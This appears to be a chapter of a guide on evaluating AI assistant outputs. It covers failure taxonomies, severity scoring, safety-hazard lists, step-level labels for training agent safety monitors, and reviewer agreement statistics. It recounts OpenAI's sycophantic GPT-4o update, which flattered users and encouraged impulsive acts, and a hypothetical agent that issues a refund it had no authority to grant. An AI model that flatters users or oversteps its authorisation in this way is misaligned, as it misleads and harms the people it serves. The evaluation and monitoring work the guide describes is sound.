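| Employee | $40 | 3,000 | $40.27 |
| Contractor | $35 | 900 | $35.80 |
| Marketplace expert | $90 | 60 | $135.00 |

Learning the standard adds less than a dollar an hour to the cost of the first two, but it raises the cost of the expert by half. The expert still makes sense when the bank needs outside knowledge more than familiarity with its own rules. A clinician who judges messages from distressed customers, for example, might need only three hours of briefing, which would bring the cost down to about $95 an hour.

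Contractors are slightly cheaper than employees in this example, but the bank has less control over how long they stay. When Google and Accenture decided to cut most of a contract team in 2023, the team's trainer warned of "irrevocable damage" to the quality of its work, because experienced people would leave and their overseas replacements would have to rush through training (Fortune, 2023). The trainer was among those trying to form a union and had reason to stress the loss. Even so, a company that replaces a whole team at once has nobody left to explain to the new reviewers how the old ones interpreted vague rules.

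Marketplaces offer even less continuity. Mercor's projects may end early, according to its listing, and its contractors work when they choose. This arrangement suits a one-off job, such as labelling 200 medical answers for a reference set. It works poorly for reviews against the bank's refund rules, because an expert who returns after three months may apply an outdated version from memory.

Employees can learn things that nobody has written down. A colleague in the complaints department can explain why the bank refunds some fees and not others, and a reviewer who finds a gap in the rules can ask the person who wrote them. But the bank can more easily overlook gaps in the written standard, because employees fill them without noticing. An occasional test with outside reviewers, who have only the written standard, would show where it is unclear.

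A mixture would probably work best for the bank. Its own staff would write the standard, settle disputes and handle urgent safety cases, while a contractor read most of the sample and outside clinicians advised on the messages staff found hardest to judge. The contract should let reviewers put questions directly to the bank's staff, give the bank access to each reviewer's original labels, and require the contractor to give notice before replacing a team.

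## Labels and taxonomies for failures

Review teams change, so labels have to make sense to people who didn't write them. "Fail" is enough to calculate a failure rate, but nobody can tell from it what to fix, or whether the verdict still holds after a policy changes, such as the refund rules.

### What a label records

A useful label has six parts. For the false refund promise, a policy reviewer might record the following:

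| Part | Entry | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Invented a refund rule | To count this failure separately from others |
| Severity | Major | To deal with the worst cases first |
| Place | The sentence promising the money within two days | To show exactly which words were wrong |
| Evidence | Account record: fee charged correctly, no refund paid | To let someone else check the verdict |
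| Version of the standard | Refund rules of 1 March | To know which labels a new rule affects |
| Reviewer | Policy reviewer 17 | To trace a run of odd labels to one person |

It is harder to record where a fault is when the assistant left something out. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had people highlight the errors in machine translations and gave them a special tag for omissions. The bank's safety reviewer could use a similar tag and highlight the customer's remark about life, since the reply contains nothing to highlight. One mistake can also produce two highlights. In one of the paper's examples, a wrongly chosen German verb makes the auxiliary verb wrong too.

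Different labels require different evidence. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of AI models that repair software, specifies what evidence annotators need before they may use each label. The bank could require the account record for "invented a refund rule", but the text of a reply would be enough to label it rude.

Software can fill in some of the parts. hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) suggests displaying the AI system's version, the automated scores and the reviewer's details next to each output. The bank should also store the system version with the label, because a failure found in March may no longer occur in the version it runs in June. But it should hide the automated scores until the reviewer has decided.

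### Harm, error and cause

The label "invented a refund rule" describes what is wrong with the text, but not who might suffer or why the assistant wrote it. Those need separate taxonomies. A taxonomy of error lists faults in the output, a taxonomy of harm lists what a failure could damage, such as health, money or privacy, and a taxonomy of cause lists the parts of the system that could have produced the faults.

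| | False refund promise | Unanswered remark about life |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Money: the customer may spend 35 euros that never arrive | Health: the customer may be at risk of suicide |
| Error | Invented rule | Omission |
| Cause | Unknown; perhaps the assistant never looked up the refund rules | Unknown; perhaps its instructions cover only payments |

If the bank put all these labels in one list, reviewers would have to choose between "financial harm" and "invented rule" for the same sentence, and both counts would come out too low. Separate lists also show that the same error can do very different amounts of harm. An invented rule about branch opening hours wastes a customer's morning, but a customer could lose their home because of an invented rule about mortgage arrears.

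A reviewer can usually identify an error from the conversation, but not its cause. For example, an assistant that misstates a refund rule may have failed to look it up, found an outdated copy, or found the right rule and ignored it. Fixing the first two means repairing the search tool or the database, while fixing the third means changing the model or its instructions. Someone has to check the system's logs to find out which happened, so the reviewer should enter "unknown" as the cause instead of guessing.

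*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) records whether the main responsibility for a failure lies with the AI agent, its surroundings or a mixture of the two, because failures that look the same to the user can need different fixes. For example, an agent's request to an outside service may keep failing. If the agent ignores the error message and repeats the same request, it needs a limit on retries. If the request was valid but the service had changed, the developers need to update the connection.

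People can agree closely on the causes of failures when they have enough technical detail. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted problems reported by users of open-source models into five broad causes, divided into 27 specific ones, such as a fault in allocating memory. Agreement between annotators exceeded 0.92 on every question. But bug reports tend to contain error messages, which a bank customer's chat lacks.

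### Building a taxonomy from the data

A list of failures copied from another company would probably include categories the bank never uses and omit some it needs. The usual alternative is open coding, in which reviewers read failures and write free notes before choosing any categories. A reviewer might write "promised a refund the rules forbid", "made up a 14-day grace period" and "quoted last year's fee".

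The source of the failures affects which categories emerge. Li and colleagues compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from public software projects on GitHub. The papers emphasised planning and reasoning, while the GitHub records were mostly about tools, infrastructure and carrying out actions. The bank should therefore collect failures from randomly sampled conversations and its specialists, as well as from complaints.

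The next step is to group the notes. Li and colleagues merged labels that described the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but differed in their cause, how to detect them or how to fix them. They kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or repair. Under these rules, the false refund and the invented grace period belong together. Last year's fee gets a separate category because, although it may look like another invented rule, the assistant could have copied it correctly from an old document.

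Each category then needs a definition and some borderline examples. The bank might define "invented a refund rule" as telling a customer they will receive money that the rules don't entitle them to. Offering a 35-euro "goodwill credit" would count if the rules don't allow one, but offering to ask a colleague about a refund would not. These examples are often more useful than the definition, because reviewers disagree mostly about borderline cases.

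A trial shows whether several people can apply the categories the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In Li and colleagues' pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. In later checks on 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from papers, two people working independently reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the question.

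A high overall agreement score can hide poor agreement on one question. In the first round of *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 on hallucinations in a model's repair, but only 0.49 on hallucinations in its understanding of the problem. They settled their differences in meetings with two more experienced researchers. Such meetings produce agreed labels, but don't show whether reviewers can apply the revised definitions consistently. After each revision, the bank should give its reviewers a fresh batch and measure agreement again.

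Someone also has to decide when the list of failure categories is complete. Many researchers stop at saturation, when new cases no longer require new categories. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) stopped after coding 150 cases without adding to the categories from its pilot. That is reasonable for common failures, but a type that makes up 1% of failures has about a 22% chance of not appearing in 150 random cases. The bank should add categories such as "ignored a possible suicide risk" in advance, on its clinicians' advice, rather than wait for an example.

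Other teams stop revising their taxonomy when it reaches a numerical target. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), four AI models label five agent runs per round and revise the taxonomy for up to five rounds. They stop early if their average kappa reaches 0.75 and a coverage score reaches 0.70. This procedure is cheap, but a maximum of 25 runs is too few to reveal rare failures, and the models may agree because they make the same mistakes. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) acknowledges that its own AI coders may share mistakes, since the four main ones are all GPT models.

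That study also suggests that the same data can support more than one valid list. The researchers ran the process six times on tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household, changing only the instructions for the first stage of coding. Every run reached saturation after four versions, but the final lists had between 16 and 20 categories. The bank can therefore choose the list that its staff find easiest to use.

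Li and colleagues rechecked their earlier records each time they added, renamed, split or merged a type. They froze the taxonomy, at 65 types in 16 families, only when these checks turned up no more recurring failures without a category. If the bank skips this step, a type of failure will seem to have started on the day its category was added, even if the assistant has been failing that way for months.

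### Scoring severity with MQM

Categories show what went wrong, but a manager choosing between two versions of an assistant may want a single number. Translators have a well-developed method for this, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A reviewer marks the type and severity of each error in a translation, and a formula turns the marks into penalty points.

Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the current scheme. It has four default levels:

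| Severity | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is |
| Major | 5 | Serious effect on its use, or an error in a prominent place |
| Critical | 25 | Text unfit for its purpose, or a risk of serious harm |

A 500-word translation with three minor errors and one major error gets 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8 penalty points, or 16 per 1,000 words. The limit in Lommel and colleagues' main example is 10 per 1,000 words, so this translation fails.

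A company can also give some types of error more weight. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an online MQM tutorial, gives the example of a text with ten minor errors of normal weight and two major errors of a type that counts double. The minor errors add 10 points and the major ones add 20 (2 errors × 5 points × a weight of 2), for a total of 30.

The limit depends on the purpose of the text. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client might accept 5 points per 1,000 words in a legal translation but 28 in technical help that users write for each other. To make such results easier to compare, MQM can convert them to a scale with the same pass mark everywhere. If 100 means no errors and 85 is the pass mark, the example above scores as follows:

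| Points allowed per 1,000 words | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 − 16 × 15 ÷ 5 | 52 | Fail |
| 10 | 100 − 16 × 15 ÷ 10 | 76 | Fail |
| 28 | 100 − 16 × 15 ÷ 28 | 91 | Pass |

The total doesn't show what kinds of errors a text contains. Eight misplaced commas also add up to 8 points, but an editor could fix them in a minute without knowing the original language. A long text can also pass with a critical error. In an otherwise perfect 10,000-word manual, one error that gives a lethal dose comes to only 2.5 points per 1,000 words, well within the limit. Many companies therefore fail any text with a critical error, whatever its total.

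A single decision about severity can also change the result. If the reviewer in the first example called the major error minor, the total would fall from 8 points to 4, or 8 per 1,000 words, and the translation would pass. Lommel and colleagues note that trained linguists often disagree about severity in short passages. They recommend samples of more than 200 sentences, about 3,400 words, for a stable score. In very long samples, however, readers lose patience as errors accumulate. One large buyer of translations would fail a single page for one major mistranslation, but would fail seven pages for three or four rather than seven.

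Different teams can count very different numbers of errors in the same text. Kocmi and colleagues compared two groups of MQM reviewers who had marked the same English-to-German translations. One group marked an average of 3.37 errors per passage and the other 0.53, but the groups agreed on which translation system was better in about 95% of the pairs of systems compared. The bank could therefore use one team's scores to compare two assistants, but it shouldn't conclude that quality has fallen if the error count rises after a new team takes over.

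Points per reply suit chatbots better than points per word, since most replies are far too short for MQM's usual samples. The bank could borrow the weights and give its reply 5 points for the false promise and 25 for the ignored remark. But 25 clumsy sentences would count as much as one ignored suicide risk, so the bank should report critical failures separately. It would also have to set its own severities. According to *Preliminary Stage*, another part of the MQM tutorial, an error can be critical in one project and minor in the next, and no single metric suits every translation.

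### Two lists of hazards

Safety reviewers can start from published taxonomies of harm, but these differ on what is harmful. AILuminate, a benchmark MLCommons uses to test chatbots, covers 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice (such as legal or financial), count as hazards only in some settings.

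China's GB/T 45654-2025, the standard on generative AI services that refers companies to the country's labelling standard, lists 31 risks. It took effect on 1 November 2025. SAMR divides the risks into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
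- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable content, for services with higher safety requirements such as medicine and finance

Some of the concerns overlap. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) notes that the technical document behind the standard includes widely recognised risks, such as bias and copyright infringement, alongside rules about China's political system and history that are specific to its censored internet. But even where the subjects match, the categories often don't:

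| Reply | AILuminate | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demeans people for their profession | Acceptable | Occupation-based discrimination |
| Urges a peaceful end to one-party rule | No matching hazard | Probably incitement to subvert state power |
| Gives sound legal advice without a disclaimer | Fails as specialised advice | No matching risk |
| Contains pornography | Sexual content | Same category as violence and obscenity |

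A company can't convert one set of labels into the other with a table like this. The Chinese standard has a single label for violence, obscenity or pornography, so the label doesn't show which of the three a reply contained. A "pass" is no easier to convert, because a reply that demeans people for their profession passes one standard and fails the other. AILuminate's human annotators need only decide whether a reply is unacceptable under any of the hazards, not which one it falls under, so the hazard recorded with a failed reply may describe the question better than the reply.

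Li and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared their taxonomy with MAST, a list of 14 ways in which groups of AI agents fail. They first matched the two lists type by type, then checked whether MAST could describe each of 50 failures. The two methods gave different results for 14 of the 50 failures.

Overall results are as hard to compare as individual labels. The Chinese standard requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of all 31 risks, and companies must update their test questions every month. MLCommons grades a chatbot mainly against a reference system. A chatbot that gave unacceptable replies to 5% of prompts would earn only "Fair" if the reference system's rate were 2%, because it would have failed more than 1.5 times as often. A 5% failure rate would pass the Chinese test, but that test uses different questions, so the same chatbot might have a different failure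 rate on it.

Neither list would be enough for the bank on its own. The bank's reply would probably pass AILuminate, because a false promise isn't advice and ignoring a remark about suicide isn't encouraging suicide. Reviewers using the Chinese standard might catch both failures, but they would give them the same label, unreliable content that can't help the user. If the bank has to report under several standards, it should keep the conversation and the evidence so that reviewers can apply each standard to the original.

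### Labelling the step where an agent goes wrong

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone notices a problem, and a label on the whole run doesn't show where the problem began. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels three points in each unsafe run. The signal is the first step at which the danger becomes visible. The boundary is the step that breaks the rules, and the last preventable step is the last point at which the harm could still be stopped. Two or all three of these points can fall on the same step.

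If the bank's assistant could issue refunds, the labels might look like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the account and finds that the fee was correct | | Continue |
| 2 | Opens a refund form | Signal | Ask for clarification |
| 3 | Enters "charged in error" and submits the form | Boundary | Stop |
| 4 | Releases the payment | Last preventable step | Stop |
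| 5 | Tells the customer that the money is coming | | Too late |

A reviewer who labelled only the final message might conclude that the agent needs better wording. The step labels direct attention to steps 2 and 3, where a check could have prevented the payment. They still don't identify the cause, which could be an omission, such as not reading the refund rules.

Gu and colleagues also describe each violation in four ways: the safety principle the agent broke (12 categories), its mistake in carrying out the task (10), the harm (10) and the source of the pressure to act unsafely (8), which may be the user, a web page, another agent or the agent itself. The first two together make up what this section has called error. The refund above would be a breach of authorisation, caused by a failure to apply a rule, with a loss of money as the harm and the agent's own error as the source.

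They used the step labels to train a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Across five safety tests, their smaller model failed to step in on time in 33% of unsafe runs before training and correctly left 64% of safe runs alone. After training, those figures were 28% and 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 did better without this training, at 22% and 88.5%, so a good monitor can be built without step labels.

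One AI model proposed the labels, and a second accepted, revised or rejected them without seeing the first model's reasoning. Gu and colleagues compared how 14 monitors ranked when any detection counted and when only timely ones did. The rankings were almost identical, which suggests that the labels for the last preventable step are not generally too early. It doesn't show that a person would choose the same steps, particularly for the signal, where people could reasonably differ about what counts as a warning. One way to find out is to have human annotators mark the steps and measure how well they agree, as *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* did for the decisive step.

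Gu and colleagues generated 512 extra unsafe runs, partly to fill categories that had few examples, but still had hardly any examples of environmental harm or of agents following a defective policy. If a monitor trained on this data reported no environmental failures, that would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

### The category missing from OpenAI's launch tests

A failure can be harder to notice when the taxonomy has no category for it than when the category exists but has no recorded cases. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

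OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Before the launch, experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these favourable results more weight than the staff's vague unease and launched the update.

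None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company knew about the problem. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, and researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. The user trial couldn't make up for the missing test, because people often enjoy being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable.

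Sycophancy is partly an error of tone, but it can harm someone's mental health. Labelling the testers' concern "tone" would have made it look minor. If testers had recorded the type of error and the potential harm separately, managers might have taken the warning more seriously.

Even with a sycophancy label, OpenAI might have launched the update, because it could have given more weight to the favourable user trial than to a few bad marks. In its account, OpenAI also does not say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If this happens before most launches, blocking every launch would be impractical, and the company would need a way to decide which concerns to investigate.

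Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions. It planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates.

The bank can prepare for missing categories by including "other" in its taxonomy and requiring a written explanation. Someone should read these explanations every week, partly because reviewers' criteria shift as they grade. Li and colleagues added a type only when several records showed the same mechanism. That rule is sensible for ordinary failures, but one explanation should be enough to add a type for anything that might endanger a customer.

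### Fine and coarse categories

Each added category slows the reviewer's choice a little. Kocmi and colleagues tested a method that keeps the highlighted errors and their severities but drops the error types. It took 32% less time than MQM and ranked translation systems about as well. The reviewers were translators or bilingual speakers without special MQM training. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) also attributes the savings mainly to removing the categories.

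If the bank could shorten a five-minute review by the same proportion, it would save about 267 hours on 10,000 replies, or more than $5,000 at $20 an hour. The cheaper labels would be good enough to choose between two versions of the assistant, but developers couldn't use them to decide whether to repair the refund tool or rewrite the instructions for distressed customers.

Reviewers don't necessarily agree less when categories are more specific, and clear definitions probably matter more than the number of categories. For failures from research papers, Li and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 on the specific failure type, but only 0.61 on the stage of the agent's work to which the failure belonged. For failures from GitHub, agreement was slightly lower on type (0.65) than on stage (0.69).

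A long list of failure types leaves few examples of each. If a bank finds 200 failures a month and sorts them into 65 types, it will have about three of each on average. A rise from three to six could easily be chance. With eight types, it would average about 25 of each, and a doubling would deserve attention.

A taxonomy with two levels avoids much of this problem. The bank could group "invented a refund rule" and "invented a deadline" under "invented a rule", report the broad category each month and use the narrow ones to plan repairs. A reviewer who can't tell which narrow category applies can choose the broad one, as Li and colleagues' annotators did when the evidence supported nothing more specific. Narrow labels can also reduce the work of changing the standard later, because the bank can add narrow categories together but has to reread the conversations to split a broad one.

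The bank's reviewers could mark the place and severity of every failure, and specialists could then assign narrow categories to all the critical failures and a random sample of the rest. Kocmi and colleagues point out that their method lets people classify the highlighted errors later. Before splitting a category, the bank should check whether anyone would act differently as a result. "Invented a refund rule" and "quoted an outdated fee" should stay separate because different teams repair them. False promises of 35 euros and 40 euros don't need separate categories, because the amount is already in the evidence.

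## Agreement between reviewers and the correct label

Even with a well-designed taxonomy, two reviewers can label the same output differently or agree on the wrong label. Companies therefore measure both reliability, which is how consistently different reviewers give the same output the same label, and correctness, which is how often a reviewer's labels match the reference set.

A manager needs both figures, because each combination calls for a different response:

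| | Labels usually match the reference set | Labels often differ from the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers usually agree | The standard and the training work. Keep testing with new cases. | Everyone has learned the same mistake, or the reference set is wrong. Have an outsider check both. |
| Reviewers often disagree | Each person is usually right but slips on different cases. Combine several verdicts. | The standard is unclear, or the work is too hard for these reviewers. Find out which before using the labels. |

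Reviewers can disagree often and still be right most of the time. If two reviewers each give the correct pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of outputs and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on only 68% of outputs.

Errors are harder to notice when reviewers agree on them. Suppose a team lead at a bank tells ten new reviewers that the refund rules don't apply to "goodwill credits". All ten pass every reply that wrongly promises one, and an eleventh reviewer with the same training would too. The bank will find the mistake only if it compares their labels with those of someone who didn't learn the rules from that lead, such as the person who wrote them.

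*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise argues that a reliability figure can't show whether a model grader is right. It recommends comparing the grader's verdicts with reference labels and reporting separately how often it accepts a bad answer and how often it rejects a good one. The bank should do the same for its human reviewers, because passing a bad reply may cost customers money and failing a good one sends developers looking for faults that don't exist.

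### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of outputs to which two reviewers give the same label. But two people who chose labels at random would also agree some of the time. Suppose two of the bank's reviewers judge the same 100 replies:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 88 | 5 |
| Reviewer A fails | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 replies, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each reviewer passed 93 replies and failed 7. If they had assigned those labels at random, the probability of both passing a given reply would be 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, and the probability of both failing it would be 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.8698.

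Cohen's kappa compares the reviewers' agreement beyond chance with the most they could have achieved. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for chance agreement, the calculation is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.8698) ÷ (1 − 0.8698) ≈ 0.23

If the reviewers had both passed 45 replies, both failed 45 and disagreed on the same ten, raw agreement would still be 0.90. But chance agreement would be only 0.50, so kappa would be 0.80.

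Raw agreement is misleading when failures are rare because most of it comes from easy passes. The bank's two reviewers failed 12 replies between them but agreed on only two of those failures. If reviewer B passed every reply without reading it, raw agreement with reviewer A would rise to 93%, while kappa would fall to 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harm from AI, reports a kappa of exactly 0 for samples in which one of two annotators gave every item the same label.

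Kappa can also be low when reviewers mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave the same score 78.6% of the time on one question and never differed by more than a point. Their kappa was still −0.11, worse than chance, because nearly all the scores fell into one category.

Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and, according to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), tends to be more stable when one label dominates. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846 for the same answers. But AC1 can be high even when a reviewer doesn't read the outputs. It is 0.89 for the bank's two reviewers and would rise to 0.92 if reviewer B passed everything unread.

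The bank should report raw agreement next to kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does. It should also report how many failures both reviewers found, because a manager learns more from a count such as "two out of 12" than from either coefficient.

With more than two reviewers, researchers use Fleiss's kappa if every output has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing, and it can treat a disagreement between ratings of 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. Both use the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

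### How far experts agree

Experts label the reference set, so their disagreements limit how precisely a company can measure anyone else's correctness. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses in serious mental health situations agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

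How good 71% to 77% agreement is depends on how many responses were undesired. If clinicians approved half of the responses, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, kappa is only 0.09 to 0.28. The clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Their disagreements matter less for that comparison than for deciding whether a particular response was safe.

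Physicians showed similar disagreement in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. They decided whether answers met criteria on topics such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the decisions were passes, kappa is just under 0.4. HealthBench's own evaluation reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, probably because it gives passes and failures equal weight.

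A Japanese version, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), compared two physicians using balanced F1, a score from 0 to 1 that also weights passes and failures equally. They scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels after adjudication. The latter scores are higher partly because, when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final answer has to match one of them.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found the lowest agreement, in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for how well the reply explained the AI's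 limits to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

The psychiatrists differed most on replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least on replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On average, individual scores were about 0.6 points from the group's average for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for ADHD. These gaps are moderate, but they would still produce a low correlation if most of the replies were of similar quality, much as kappa falls when nearly everything passes.

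In contrast, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found that clinicians can agree well when rating how chatbots handle suicide risk. They used 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI models playing people with different levels of risk. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the person to human help. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, above the preset minimum of 0.70. But the three clinicians disagreed on a quarter of the ratings, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

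### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers disagree because someone was careless, because the standard is unclear, or because they judge the case differently. A company can test which cause applies. Careless reviewers often change their verdict when they see the same reply again a few weeks later. If the standard is unclear, reviewers will explain it in different ways, and they will agree more on new cases once somebody has rewritten it. Reviewers who judge the case differently will repeat their verdicts and give consistent reasons for them.

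Little of the disagreement in HealthBench seems to come from a few bad reviewers. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose grading stood out, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But no physician judged the same case twice, so the number of slips is unknown and could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

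Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. They seem to agree more easily on whether an answer handles an open medical question well than on cases where each has to guess facts about the patient. The bank can easily supply some of the missing context, for instance by showing reviewers the account record. This will probably help only a little, because these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

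Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists and found real differences of judgement. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 for explaining the AI's limits, because so few reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. All three had practised using the scale in a 90-minute session. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice would help, since agreement would require one psychiatrist to give up a defensible view of good care.

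A company can still decide such a question for its reviewers. Under the standard that Bentley and colleagues used, a chatbot that doesn't say it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. Clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items like this one, which probably helped them agree. All of them also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the standard, whereas Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds.

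Even if clinicians apply a specific rule consistently, the rule may be wrong. A psychiatrist who considers the reminder essential could follow Spring Health's standard and still believe that the standard lets harmful replies through. That disagreement is with the people who write the standard, and they can settle it once instead of leaving it to each reviewer.

### Replies with more than one reasonable label

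Sometimes one reviewer could defend two different labels. Suppose the bank's assistant writes, "I'll see what I can do about the fee." A reviewer could pass this reply because it promises nothing, or fail it because it may raise false hopes. If the form accepts only one verdict, it won't record that the other was also acceptable.

Sometimes more than one label for an output is reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that it can lead companies to choose the wrong model grader. Companies usually pick the grader whose labels best match people's, but people and graders may choose differently among the reasonable labels.

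Suppose the bank's reviewers find both verdicts reasonable for 100 replies like the one above, and choose "pass" when they have to pick one. Grader A gives both verdicts when asked for every reasonable answer, but "fail" when limited to one. Grader B gives only "pass" both times. On single verdicts, grader B matches the reviewers 100 times and grader A never does, so the bank chooses grader B. If the bank wants to hold back every reply that a reasonable reviewer might fail, this is the wrong choice, because grader A would have caught all 100 and grader B catches none.

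Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial AI models as graders on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as factual consistency, fluency and toxicity. The graders rated each item repeatedly, sometimes giving one label and sometimes giving every label they rated as reasonable. They differed widely in which single label they gave when more than one was reasonable. When a grader had chosen "not fluent" for a summary, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across graders.

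Each person had given only one label per output in the datasets, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated different ways those people might have chosen between equally reasonable labels. They then selected the best grader by various measures of agreement and tested how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a quality was. Graders chosen on single labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing full sets of reasonable labels. For fluency, one single-label measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

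These models are old, and the size of the effect depends on how people really resolve ties, which the experiment could only simulate. When ties were uncommon, one of the single-label measures did nearly as well as the full sets. The bank should therefore check how common ties are in its own reviews before changing its whole process.

The easiest remedy is to remove the ties by adding a "maybe" option or a rule for borderline cases. Where that isn't possible, reviewers can mark every label they consider reasonable, although this takes more thought. They may not have to do this for every item, since collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items brought almost the full benefit in the experiments.

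### Four ways to settle a disagreement

A majority vote works best against careless mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if all three wrongly believe that goodwill credits don't count as refunds, voting won't correct the mistake and will make the wrong label look more certain.

Discussion is better when the standard is unclear, because it shows the standard's author which wording to correct. Reviewers should record their own labels before discussing them, as the two annotators for *Move Fast and Mend Things* did. Otherwise, domineering raters can get their way, as they could in GlobalLogic's consensus meetings. Jafari and colleagues also warn that if experts talk for long enough, their labels may reflect pressure to conform more than independent judgement.

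An expert should decide when the answer depends on knowledge the reviewers lack, or when someone with authority has to choose between two readings of a rule. But expert rulings don't always change much. Bentley and colleagues had a psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rate each conversation. The three split two to one on 113 of 450 ratings, and the psychologist was in the minority in only seven of those 113. For work like this, a company could accept the majority verdict and save the expert's time for harder cases.

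When experts hold different views of good care, the choice of expert determines which label counts as correct. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study would have marked down almost every reply for not explaining the AI's limits, while another would have given nearly all of them a 3 or higher.

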